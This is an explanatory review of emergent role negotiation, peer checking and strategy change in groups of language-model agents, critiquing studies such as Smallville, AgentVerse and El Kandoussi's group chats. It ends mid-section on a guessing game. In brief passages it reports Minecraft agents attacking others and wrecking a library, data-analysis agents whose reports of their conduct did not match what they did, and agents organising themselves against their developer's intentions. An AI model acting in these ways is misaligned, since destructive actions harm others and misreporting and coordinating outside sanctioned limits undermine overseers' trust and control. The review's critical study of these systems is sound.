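# Emergent role negotiation, peer checking and strategy change in groups of language model agents

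## How agents in a shared conversation influence one another

Researchers and companies sometimes put several AI agents into one written conversation and give the group a task. Each *agent* is a language model that software calls repeatedly, with its own instructions and sometimes with tools or a memory, and that acts on what it reads. In some of these conversations, the agents divide the work, check one another's results or change course without being instructed to. Such behaviour counts as *emergent* if it is a pattern of the whole group, it depends on the agents interacting, and no instruction or rule of the surrounding software prescribes it. Some well-known cases meet only part of this definition.

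### Models, agents and harnesses

A *language model* is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A few hundred rounds of this *next-token prediction* make a message. If the message consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and $c$ is the context, meaning all the text in front of the model when the message begins, then

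$$p(\text{message} \mid c) = p(w_1 \mid c)\; p(w_2 \mid c, w_1) \cdots p(w_n \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}).$$

Since the draws are random, the same context can lead to different messages on different occasions.

The probabilities come from the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary use does not change them. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example of a user who tells a model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can use this for the rest of the session, for instance to write a welcome email, but its weights have not changed, so the next user gets no benefit. To change the weights, a developer has to train the model further, which is slow and expensive. Likewise, an agent can use what it "learns" from another agent during a conversation only because the words are in the text it reads.

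A language model on its own completes a text and retains nothing afterwards. The software that turns it into an agent is called the *harness*. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state and when execution may stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds routing messages between agents, the job that matters most for groups. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness.

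Two pieces of text pass through the harness on every turn. The *system prompt* contains the standing instructions an agent receives before the conversation starts, and it can differ between agents. The *shared transcript* is the record of messages that all the agents read and add to.

### The loop

Write $s_i$ for the system prompt of agent $i$ and $T_k$ for the transcript after $k$ messages. A conversation then runs like this:

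1. The harness picks an agent $i$ to speak, by a fixed order or some other rule.
2. It joins $s_i$ and $T_k$ into one text and passes that text to the agent's model.
3. The model generates a message, which amounts to a random draw: $m_{k+1} \sim p_i(m \mid s_i, T_k)$.
4. The harness appends the message, so that $T_{k+1}$ is $T_k$ plus $m_{k+1}$. If the message asks for a tool, the harness runs the tool and usually appends the result too.
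5. The harness picks the next agent, whose draw now depends on the longer text. The loop continues until a stopping rule ends it.

(The subscript on $p_i$ is there because agents in one group may run on different models. If they all run on the same one, only the system prompts distinguish them.)

Agents influence each other only in steps 2 to 4. One agent can affect another only through text that the harness later shows it, or through something both can reach, such as a folder of files or a game world, so a message that the harness withholds affects no one. The text has a maximum length, so in a long conversation the harness must cut or summarise it, and from then on $T_k$ is what remains.

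Two agents with the same weights and the same prompt tend to say similar things even if neither sees the other's messages, so similarity between agents is poor evidence that one has influenced the other.

Shared conversations are also unstable. An early message stays in the context from which every later message is sampled, so a chance difference in the second message can make the tenth entirely different. Van Duijn and colleagues give this as one reason results from groups of agents are harder to reproduce than results from single models. A single transcript is one sample from a very wide distribution, and a striking exchange in it may be rare.

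### Where a behaviour can come from

The loop has four ingredients, and any behaviour in the conversation can owe something to each.

Some of an agent's habits come from its model's *weights*, which also reflect any training the developer added after the model first learned from text. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) observed one such habit in a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. An agent planning a party rarely rejected the others' suggestions, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, even though they did not suit her character. The researchers suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests politely. If so, some of the apparent cooperation in the town came from the model's earlier training rather than from the agents' interactions.

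The *prompt* can bring about a behaviour through explicit instruction or by implication. For example, a system prompt that gives an agent a name and mentions a group chat implies that there are other participants to respond to.

Agents in a shared conversation influence one another through the transcript, for better or worse. In *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), groups of agents discussed grade-school mathematics problems. With gpt-3.5-turbo, an agent that started with the right answer sometimes dropped it after a peer's mistaken criticism, which caused roughly 10% of the errors on that test. GPT-4 agents did not show this pattern. The harness was the same, so the difference must come from how the two models' weights responded to a wrong message in the context.

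The *harness* determines which agents read what, and its effects are easy to mistake for psychological ones. In Park and colleagues' simulated town, each agent had a private store of memories instead of a shared transcript. The harness scored every memory by recency, importance and relevance, then placed the highest-scoring ones in the agent's prompt. One resident, Tom, said in an interview that he was not sure there was a Valentine's party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. He gave this contradictory answer because the harness had retrieved his memory of that plan but not his memory of hearing about the party, not because he was being evasive.

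A small invented example shows how the four combine. Two agents each have to choose between task A and task B. If each picks at random and neither sees the other's choice, they duplicate work half the time. Now let the agents speak in turn, and suppose that the second, having read the first's announcement, picks the same task with probability 0.1. The chance of duplication becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1,$$

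so it falls from 50% to 10%. Nobody assigned a role. Still, the prompt set out two tasks and presumably said something about a joint goal, the harness made one agent wait for the other, and the 0.1 reflects conversational habits that the model picked up in training, where people who hear "I'll do A" mostly go and do B. The announcement itself, in the transcript, is only the part one can see.

Changing one ingredient at a time changes the result:

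| Arrangement | Chance that both pick the same task |
|---|---|
| Neither reads the other, no preference | 50% |
| Neither reads the other, both lean 80% towards task A | 68% |
| Second reads the first, repeats its choice with probability 0.1 | 10% |
| As above, but the announcement arrives in only half the runs | 30% |
| Second reads the first, repeats its choice with probability 0.9 | 90% |

The 68% comes from $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, and it matters because real models have preferences. Agents that share weights can duplicate each other's work far more than agents choosing by coin flip would, so 50% may be the wrong baseline. In the last row, the second agent imitates the first when it could have complemented it. That pair interacts exactly as much as the 10% pair.

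The table also omits how often the second agent ends up with each task. In the 10% arrangement, it still ends up with task A in half of all runs and task B in the other half, just as it did when choosing blindly. Someone who studied only that agent's choices would miss the coordination, because it exists only in the relation between the two agents' choices. Claims about a group therefore need data on how its members' choices relate.

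The factors involved are much harder to separate in real systems. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that researchers mostly proceed by trial and error and seldom know why a multi-agent system works. They propose separating the task from the system and, within the system, separating what the designer fixes beforehand (such as who reports to whom) from what happens to information during a run. They also define a "collaboration gain" to compare groups with single agents more fairly, since several agents use more computation than one and more computation often helps by itself.

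$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S},$$

where $\Phi_M$ is the group's performance and $\Phi_S$ is the best that a single agent can do on the same total budget. Only a value above 1 suggests that working together added anything.

This is a sensible measure of whether a group is worth the resources it uses, but it doesn't show whether a behaviour is emergent. A group with rigidly assigned roles could score well above 1. Two agents could also divide the work on their own and score below 1 because their discussion used up the budget.

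### Degrees of scripting

An *explicit script* is an instruction or program rule that prescribes the social behaviour under study, such as an assigned role or a compulsory review. Studies vary widely in how much scripting they use. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a spectrum of researcher control. At one end, every agent has a persona, an objective and a protocol to follow, and at the other, agents are placed in an open environment without roles. They stress that the difference is one of degree, since even the most open simulation contains design choices that shape its outcome.

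The benchmark experiments in *AgentVerse* are largely scripted. One agent acts as recruiter and writes descriptions of the experts the task needs. For mathematics and coding, one agent then proposes a solution, others review it, and an evaluator judges it. The mathematics reviewers are prompted to double-check the solution and then work out the correct one step by step. When a reviewer finds a mistake, this is evidence that it can check another agent's work, but not that agents review each other without being told to.

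A prompt can also name the desired behaviour without specifying who does what. For tasks that required web searches and other tools, Chen and colleagues told their agents to talk the problem over, break it into small sub-tasks and assign one to each member. The prompt did not assign the searching to a particular agent. An observer could learn something from which agent took which sub-task, or from how the agents settled a disagreement, but the prompt already required them to divide the work.

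*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) uses a far less scripted system prompt, with only two lines. One gives the agent a nickname and places it in a group chat, and the other lists the nicknames of the other agents. The prompt doesn't assign a role, ask the agents to cooperate or prescribe a format. The groups mixed seven models, including LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, and discussed a fictional project, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a three-month deadline.

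El Kandoussi also ran groups without the list of peers, groups without the agent's own name, and groups with no system prompt at all. With no system prompt, the agents' behaviour became much more uniform. Even an empty prompt does not remove all scripting, though. The agents still received the project brief, and a brief with a budget and a deadline suggests that someone should handle the money and someone the schedule. The harness still passed messages between agents, and the models had been trained on many accounts of human meetings.

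It therefore helps to check how closely an experiment's instructions match the behaviour it reports. A long prompt with detailed rules on Python style may leave agents free to choose their own roles, while a single sentence such as "divide the work among you" prescribes all of the reported behaviour.

### Two early experiments

Much of the talk of emergence in groups of language model agents goes back to two projects of 2023.

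Park and colleagues built Smallville, a village in the style of the computer game The Sims, with 25 agents. A paragraph of text gave each agent an occupation and some relationships. The agents planned their days, met, talked, and stored what happened in their memories. The researchers gave one agent, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party from 5 to 7 p.m. At first only Isabella knew of the party, but after two days of game time 13 of the 25 agents did. The researchers interviewed every agent and checked its memory for the conversation in which it had heard the news, so the 13 did not include agents that only claimed to know. Isabella's friend Maria helped her decorate the café and invited Klaus. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had a conflicting commitment, and four expressed interest when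 asked but had made no plan to come.

The paper claimed that these social behaviours were "emergent rather than pre-programmed", and its abstract says that they grew from a single notion supplied by a user. The body of the paper shows that the researchers scripted a good deal more, including Maria's crush on Klaus and the party's host, date and hour. The result still has value, because nobody scripted the invitations, the route the news took or the decorating, and a conventional game would have needed separate instructions for each guest. Van Duijn and colleagues call the simulation largely but not fully unscripted, which seems about right.

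The party figures come from one run of the village simulation, so they don't show how often a party fails or which component it depends on. Park and colleagues did test agents with parts of their memory removed, and 100 human judges found them less believable, but those tests compared individual agents' answers in interviews. The researchers chose not to rerun the village for each version because the runs would have diverged, and the simulation had taken days and cost thousands of dollars. They described the robustness of their agents as "largely unknown".

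The other doubt concerns training data. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the line between emergence and retrieval is thin. When agents arrive at a norm, they may have worked it out between them, or the model may have reproduced one from its training data. They raise this about social norms and about a later simulation in the game Minecraft in which agents became farmers and guards, but it applies at least as well to the Valentine's Day party. The training data of any English language model contains the sequence of inviting people, decorating, asking someone along and arriving at five. It could not contain the fact that a particular agent heard about this particular party from Isabella, so the spread of information is a sturdier finding than the coordination of the party.

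The second project, *AgentVerse*, had GPT-4 agents gather materials and craft objects together in Minecraft. Chen and colleagues sorted the behaviours they saw into three groups and presented them all as emergent. In the first group, agents volunteered. When Alice proposed to gather sugar cane while Bob waited, Bob suggested that both should gather, and on another occasion Alice and Bob finished their own jobs and offered to help Charlie find leather. In the second, agents conformed. Charlie started crafting irrelevant items, the others criticised this, and Charlie admitted the mistake and returned to the task. In the third, some agents were destructive, attacking other agents or wrecking a village library to get materials faster. A survey of role-playing models, *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), repeated the three categories as emergent behaviours, without the details of the set-up.

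Each agent had the role of an experienced Minecraft player. The agents spoke in a fixed order to assign tasks, and they marked the end of the discussion with a special token once the group agreed. Another agent then read the conversation and extracted each player's assignment. After a round of play, the harness reported every agent's inventory and its finished and failed sub-tasks, and a new discussion began. When Alice and Bob offered to help, both had finished, the report listed Charlie as unfinished, and it was their turn to speak in a meeting about who does what next. An offer of help was close to the only sensible thing to write, because the harness had removed most of the alternatives, though it did not dictate the offer.

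The paper's appendix gives prompts only for the other experiments, so it is unclear how far the Minecraft instructions called for teamwork. Chen and colleagues remark that such behaviours also appeared in the tool tasks, where the prompt demanded coordination at length. They illustrate each behaviour with examples but give no frequencies, so the reader cannot tell whether Bob's suggestion was typical or an unusually good example. Van Duijn and colleagues treat *AgentVerse* as a borderline case, a role-based system in which some behaviour nevertheless went beyond the design. This is convincing for the attack on the library, because it is hard to imagine an instruction that asked for it. For volunteering, the evidence does not rule out that the agents were following instructions to cooperate.

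### Role negotiation, cross-verification and strategy adaptation

The disputes about Smallville and Minecraft are partly about words. "Volunteering" and "conformity" describe how an exchange seems to a human reader, and it is hard to say what would count as their absence. Role negotiation, peer checking and strategy change can be defined more precisely.

*Role negotiation* means that agents propose, accept, contest or exchange responsibilities through messages. It takes at least two messages, one that allocates some work and one in which another agent agrees, objects or offers a swap. Bob's reply to Alice about the sugar cane meets this definition, but the pair in the invented example may not, because if the second agent reads "I'll take A" and silently starts on B, they have divided the work without negotiating. Stable differences between agents are *role differentiation* and are not enough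 to show negotiation, since they can arise because one model is wordier than another or tends to write code. It is worth checking separately whether the agents afterwards do what they agreed, since a model can produce a fluent agreement that has no effect on its later actions.

*Cross-verification* means that one agent tests another's output against evidence or by redoing the work. Agreement alone does not show that this happened. In one *AgentVerse* task, for example, a reviewer that found a response perfect had to reply only "Agree", under the instruction "Do not output your reason for agreeing!", so the transcript looks the same whether or not the reviewer tested anything. A trace of the work, such as a recalculation, a program run or a source lookup, is better evidence of checking. An experiment with planted errors is better still, because it measures how often the agent approves wrong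 solutions as well as correct ones. An agent that approves 95% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones is hardly checking at all, however thorough its comments sound. If it approved only 20% of the wrong ones, it would be telling them apart, and the trace should then show how.

An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence here. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, studied single agents that analyse data and found that the agents' reports of their conduct often did not match what they did. One current model, GPT-6-Luna, explicitly tried to restrain its search for striking results, yet it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was statistically significant.

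Gunsilius and colleagues hold an agent's model, tools, settings and prompt fixed, change the data, and count how often the agent makes the same choice. This works because a researcher can reset an agent and run it again with no memory of the earlier attempt, which isn't possible with a human analyst. The method also applies to groups. A researcher can go back to, say, message 12 of a conversation, alter or delete it, and rerun the conversation from that point many times.

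*Strategy adaptation* needs this kind of replay because it is defined causally. New information must cause an agent to change its behaviour, and the change must fit the information. Suppose a group building a program learns at message 12 that a software library it relies on no longer works. If the agents change their plan in 60% of the runs with that message and in 55% of the runs without it, they would mostly have changed it anyway. If the figures are 60% and 5%, the message caused most of the changes. To count as adaptation, the new plan must also avoid the broken library. Some *AgentVerse* agents lost marks in mathematics by abandoning correct answers because a peer objected. The objections caused the change but contained no evidence against the answers, so these agents were not adapting in this sense. Charlie's return to the leather may have been adaptation, but testing this would require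 a run in which Alice and Bob kept their criticism to themselves, and Chen and colleagues do not report one.

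## Taking and negotiating roles when none are assigned

El Kandoussi's groups with the two-line prompt are a good place to check whether roles form without anyone assigning them. El Kandoussi varied the set-up across 12 conditions and collected 208 conversations, with 13,786 messages in total. The mixed groups contained seven models: LLaMA 3.3 70B, LLaMA 4 Maverick, LLaMA 4 Scout, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Most groups planned the food delivery app, and some planned an open-air festival.

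### Comparing behaviour profiles

Two further models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every message and marked whether it did any of five things:

- said something short and empty, such as "Got it." (under 15 words)
- commented on the conversation itself
- assigned a task to another agent by name
- named at least two specific technologies
- agreed with another agent by name

A mark counted only if both models gave it. The two models agreed well with each other, and a human who coded 609 of the messages agreed with Gemini nearly as well.

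The share of an agent's messages that carry each mark gives five numbers, the agent's *behaviour profile*. El Kandoussi compared profiles by their *cosine similarity*. For two profiles $u$ and $v$ this is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_5 v_5}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_5^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_5^2}}.$$

Shares are never negative, so the result lies between 0 (no behaviour in common) and 1 (the same mix of behaviours). Suppose an invented agent X assigns tasks in 30% of its messages and names technologies in 40%, while an agent Y names technologies in 40% and agrees with someone in 30%. Each square root is 0.5, so the similarity is $0.4 \times 0.4 / (0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.64$. An agent that does everything X does but half as often has a similarity of 1 with X, because the measure depends only on the mix of behaviours.

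These are the averages over pairs of agents:

| Condition | Runs | Mean similarity | p-value against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven different models, neutral nicknames (baseline) | 21 | 0.56 | – |
| No list of the other agents | 15 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| No nickname for the agent itself | 15 | 0.68 | 0.395 |
| Real model names as nicknames | 21 | 0.77 | 0.001 |
| Eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B | 21 | 0.85 | 0.000006 |
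| Empty system prompt | 15 | 0.89 | below 0.001 |

The agents in a mixed baseline group differed from one another a little more than X and Y do, and copies of one model differed much less.

### Different roles or different habits?

El Kandoussi calls the gap between 0.56 and 0.85 the study's strongest result, and as a measurement it looks solid. The trouble is what it measures. Every agent in a mixed group is a different model, so any difference between agents is also a difference between models. Suppose that Qwen tends to list technologies and Scout tends to write "Got it", whoever else is in the chat. Seven models with habits like these would produce seven distinct profiles without dividing any work, and eight copies of one model would produce eight similar profiles for the same reason. (The 0.85 also comes from LLaMA 3.3 70B alone. Eight copies of Kimi K2 might score quite differently.)

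To test whether the agents' profiles came from interaction, El Kandoussi ran a control in which each agent worked alone. Only 4.2% of the isolated agents' messages carried any of the five marks, compared with 64.3% in the baseline groups, and four of the marks never appeared. El Kandoussi concludes that the profiles arise from interaction and are not "pre-existing model defaults".

That conclusion is too strong, because the definitions guarantee much of the result. An agent with no peers cannot assign a task to a named peer or agree with one, and it has little reason to write "Got it" or comment on the conversation. Only the mark for mentioning technologies doesn't require someone to address. It fell from 39% of messages in groups to 4% in isolation, so the group did affect what the models wrote. But a transcript full of technology names could lead every model to mention more technologies,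 which wouldn't explain why the models differ.

A better control would be to show all seven models the same prerecorded conversation and ask each for the next message. If their profiles then differed as much as they did in live groups, the differences would come from the models rather than from the group interaction.

The existing data would also allow an easier test. Connection errors limited Kimi K2 to between 1 and 10 messages per conversation instead of the expected 11. Its messages contained unusually many empty remarks and comments on the process. If the agents had been filling complementary roles, the others should have commented on the process more in conversations where Kimi K2 was nearly silent. El Kandoussi recomputed the main results without Kimi K2 and found them almost unchanged, but did not check whether the other agents compensated in this way.

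The prompt ablations, in which El Kandoussi removed parts of the prompt, raise a similar problem. Removing the list of peers changed nothing. Removing the agent's own nickname made no statistically significant difference, although with 15 runs the rise in similarity from 0.56 to 0.68 could easily be real. Only removing both lines brought the similarity up to 0.89. El Kandoussi takes this to mean that a minimal social setting activates the differences between models. The result may instead reflect the loss of names, because two of the five marks require an agent to use another agent's name. With either line in place, names can enter the conversation, since agents can read them in the list or sign their own messages. With neither line, names may not enter at all unless the harness labels each message with its sender, and El Kandoussi does not specify whether it does. Without those two marks,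 the invented agents X and Y would each have only 40% technology left, and their similarity would rise from 0.64 to 1, even though both may still be handing out work and agreeing as before without using names.

When the agents appeared under real model names, such as "LLaMA 4 Maverick" or "GPT-OSS 120B", all of them received more marks for naming technologies and fewer for assigning tasks and agreeing. El Kandoussi suggests that model names carry signals about brand and size which make the agents more uniform, and recommends neutral nicknames to preserve diversity. However, the codebook's published definition doesn't exclude the agents' own names, so a message that addresses two agents by model name could count as naming two specific technologies. Someone would have to recount the messages with the agents' names masked before the 0.77 could support advice to designers.

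The agents may still have negotiated roles. In one conversation, Maverick proposed a division of work by asking Agent-B to update the development environment and Agent-C to finish the payment integration by Thursday. But the coding treats each message separately, so it does not record whether Agent-C accepted the request, objected to it or ignored it. A message coded as agreement could also concern an opinion about the user interface rather than a job. Nobody could have checked the work either, because the project was fictional and had no development environment to update. El Kandoussi has published the transcripts, so another researcher could link each request to its reply.

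### When one agent crashes

El Kandoussi included an eighth member in the baseline groups, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the hosting service had withdrawn. Every call to it returned a notice that the model was no longer available, which the harness passed on to the group. The prompt had no instructions for what to do if a member failed.

Agents responded to the crash 13 times, in 6 of the 21 baseline conversations. In eight of these responses an agent only noted the absence, in two it took over work, and in three it redistributed work. The other 15 conversations contained no recorded response. El Kandoussi advises designers that groups "naturally redistribute responsibilities" when an agent fails, but five messages in 21 conversations are weak evidence for that claim.

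It is also unclear what the other agents could have taken over. DeepSeek R1 had never contributed anything, so its only responsibilities were ones that other agents had given it. The notice was also a message in the shared transcript, so a reply to it is fairly unsurprising. One of the paper's examples of compensation is a polite reply to a software announcement, in which Scout thanks Agent-G for the heads-up about the withdrawn model and promises to look at the recommended alternatives. However, the count includes only messages that refer to the crashed agent, so it would miss an agent that silently picked up a neglected task.

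The rate depended heavily on the speaking order. With the same models and prompt, the groups produced about 0.6 responses per conversation in the usual order and 3.5 when El Kandoussi shuffled it. The paper does not explain the difference. Because the rate can change more than fivefold with the order of turns, it is weak evidence about any general tendency of groups to cover for missing members.

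### Negotiating a label

The exchanges in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, a paper from an EMNLP 2025 workshop, look more like negotiation. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which agents had to agree on a short thematic label for an online comment, a task social scientists call *inductive coding*. They chose 500 comments that human annotators had disagreed about, and ran each through groups of two, three and five agents for one to five rounds. The agents used up to five different models, including versions of Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek R1.

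The agents had no assigned roles, but they followed a strict procedure. Each agent first proposed a label. The agents then revised their labels in a fixed order while reading one-sentence summaries of what the others had written. After that, each agent wrote a final label based on the whole discussion.

In one discussion, the opening proposals included "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" and "Gendered Representation in Mining Media", and all five agents ended with "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which combines one agent's phrase with a word from another's. In another, the agents began with labels such as "Misguided Compassion" and "Criticizing Enabling Culture" and all settled on "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". Parfenova and colleagues point out that in reaching this agreement, the agents lost distinctions they had drawn in their first proposals.

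The agents in these examples propose, revise and adopt the wording of a label, so "negotiation-like" is a fair description. However, the study cannot show role negotiation, because every agent had the same job throughout and there were no responsibilities to divide.

The agents' labels generally converged. Parfenova and colleagues measured how much the labels overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the most formal of their five prompts, five-agent groups averaged 0.62 after one round and 0.71 after five. When prompted to take the perspective of a social scientist, they averaged 0.28 and 0.33. More discussion increased the overlap, but the choice of prompt made a much bigger difference than four extra rounds.

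The study also reports that some models had more influence than others. The researchers measured influence by comparing each agent's label with every other agent's label from the round before. Gemma and DeepSeek seemed influential in the early rounds, and LLaMA 3.3 gained influence later, especially with Gemma and Mistral.

Similarity over time is weak evidence of influence, however. All the agents read the same comment, so an agent that always picks the most obvious label will look influential whenever the others reach that label a round later. The paper's descriptions of DeepSeek also seem to conflict, since it absorbs its peers' framing in one place and is a consistent source for them in another. Replaying a discussion with one agent's label changed would show whether the others follow it. Parfenova and colleagues did not do this, so unequal influence is only a plausible reading of their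 data.

Agents grew alike in this experiment but differed widely in El Kandoussi's groups, even though LLaMA 3.3 70B and LLaMA 4 Maverick took part in both. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Parfenova and colleagues compared the content of answers to a question that called for the same answer from everyone, while El Kandoussi compared styles of talking in an open-ended planning meeting. People can agree completely on a plan even when one of them does most of the talking.

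### Letting agents choose their roles

Neither experiment shows whether a group benefits when its members decide their own roles. El Kandoussi left evaluating the quality of the plans for future work, and van Duijn and colleagues observe that research on agents without assigned roles is often closer to ethnography than to benchmarking. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) did score the results, in a comparison described as covering 25,000 tasks, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic business problems, from a simple security review to disputes between executives with conflicting interests.

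Four ways of organising a group matter most here. They differ in who chooses the roles, but also in what each agent knows when it acts:

| Arrangement | Who chooses an agent's role | What the agent can see | Quality, 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Quality, 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A central agent | Its assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The agent itself | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
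| Broadcast | The agent itself | What the others say they intend to do | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | The agent itself | Roles from earlier tasks only | 0.503 | not reported |

The two main results come from different models. The sequential arrangement beat the coordinator by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by about 12% with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. It beat the shared arrangement, which Dochkina calls fully autonomous, by 44% in a pilot with the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

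Dochkina uses the term "endogeneity paradox" for the finding that the best results came from neither the most control nor the most freedom. The finding would be less of a paradox if we ignored the table's second column and kept the third.

Agents in the shared arrangement have more freedom than those in the sequential one only in the sense that they all act at once and cannot see what the others are doing. They are in the same position as the two agents who pick tasks blindly and duplicate half their work, and Dochkina attributes the poor result to duplicated roles. In the sequential arrangement, a later agent can read the earlier agents' work and add what is missing.

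The broadcast result fits this explanation. Agents that announced their intentions and then all decided simultaneously did barely better than agents that announced nothing. If two agents both announce that they will handle the legal questions, both may then switch to the budget, whereas an agent can't switch away from work it has already finished.

The 14% advantage over the coordinator therefore combines the effects of choosing one's own role and reading what others have finished. A group with a fixed order and assigned roles would separate the two effects, but Dochkina does not report one. The nearest substitute is a smaller, eight-agent comparison of fixed and self-chosen roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with self-chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, a gain of 3.5% from free choice. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with self-chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, a loss of 9.6%. Yet GLM-5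 gained 12% from the sequential arrangement. The conditions differ in other ways too, but most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing completed work, and little from choosing roles.

#### Why fixed roles helped the weaker model

Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps only above a certain level of capability. This makes sense because an agent that chooses its own role must work out what the task needs, notice what others have covered, judge whether it can supply the rest, and then stick to its choice. A model that makes mistakes at any of these steps leaves gaps or repeats work. Assigning a fixed role avoids this problem, but the role is sometimes the wrong one.

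The evidence for a threshold is limited to one model that did worse with free choice, GLM-5, which the same paper elsewhere lists among its strong models. Dochkina points out that Claude agents withdrew from tasks in 8.6% of cases and GLM-5 agents in only 0.8%, and takes this as a sign that GLM-5 is worse at judging its own competence. But she also writes that models below the threshold withdraw too often and leave tasks incomplete. The two explanations could be true of different models, but they can't both explain why GLM-5 did worse.

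#### How Dochkina scored quality

Another language model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the quality score is the total divided by 16. No humans checked the scores, and Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour long answers. This could bias the comparison, because a solution whose later parts build on its earlier parts may well be longer and read more smoothly, whether or not it is more correct.

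Some of the scores are implausible as measures of ability. In a separate test with 32 agents in structures that Dochkina designed, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. She interprets this as a sign that strong reasoning models perform worse when they cannot organise themselves. But DeepSeek v3.2 got the highest score in the same test, 0.978. Usage limits also kept some models from completing all their tasks, which might explain part of the pattern.

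#### 5,006 role names

Groups of eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, which Dochkina presents as an emergent property, along with the agents' voluntary withdrawal from tasks. However, the sequential protocol requires each agent to select a role and decide whether to take part. The paper does not include the prompts, which Dochkina promises to release later, so readers cannot tell whether agents were given examples of roles, asked for new ones or encouraged to step aside. The protocol left the choice of role to the agents, so any emergence would have to be in which roles they chose.

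The number of role names doesn't show how many different roles the agents took, because "security analyst" and "security reviewer" may be the same job. Groups of 64 agents came up with 5,010 names, almost exactly as many as groups of eight, which is surprising if more names mean a finer division of work. The agents also rarely kept a role from one task to the next, which may be useful flexibility but means the differences between them weren't stable.

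There is some direct evidence that an agent's role label may not reflect the work it does. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed model different role prompts on the same 200 questions, each of which required facts from several documents. Changing the labels did not reliably improve the answers or the use of evidence. The researchers then built roles from records of what agents had done, such as when they searched and whether they found anything useful, and trained a model to use them. That system answered 31.5% of the questions exactly right, compared with 20.0% for a team without roles. The experiment concerns roles that a designer supplies, so it doesn't show that Dochkina's agents all did the same work under different names. It does suggest looking at the work itself, for instance at which parts of a solution each agent contributed and whether they overlap. *Emergent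 Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) goes further by testing statistically whether agents' contributions complement each other, and is one of the few works to compare groups against null models.

### Copies of one model

Agents that share a model and a prompt have the same habits, so any division of labour among them has to come from chance, timing or what they read. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments of this kind with newer Claude models, which show how strong the tendency to duplicate can be. In one, 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game together, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents that could talk to one another each had to make something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by following rays of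 light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

Anthropic also tested whether assigned roles help. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game under one of three prompts. One instructed them to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and the third put a "CEO" agent in charge of assignments. The prompts made little difference, but all the games were bad, which makes it hard to tell whether one way of organising is better than another.

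The choice of model mattered more. Groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced many conflicting code changes that never made it into the shared version. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly because each agent kept to its own files, which is a division of labour of a sort but needs hardly any negotiation. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 regularly worked on each other's files and still got their changes accepted.

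The most promising case of roles among identical agents comes from a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and reports that they built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Differences in model or instructions cannot explain this specialisation. Anthropic does not say how many agents specialised, how long they kept to their speciality or whether they agreed on it in the forum, so the specialisation could also have come from agents continuing with whatever they found first.

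Agents have also organised themselves against their developer's intentions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), staff of the evaluation group METR and of Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents meant to work separately had formed a loose organisation in which some assigned work to others.

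## Testing whether roles complement each other

Agents can differ without complementing each other. El Kandoussi's behaviour profiles record that one agent talks about technology while another hands out tasks, but they don't show whether either makes up for something the other leaves out. Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University tested for complementary roles in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The experiment uses a game that identical players usually cannot win.

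### The guessing game

Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50. The harness adds up the numbers, compares the sum with a hidden target and gives every agent the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". Then they guess again. Each agent sees only its own past guesses and the feedback. The agents cannot send messages, and they don't know how many players there are.

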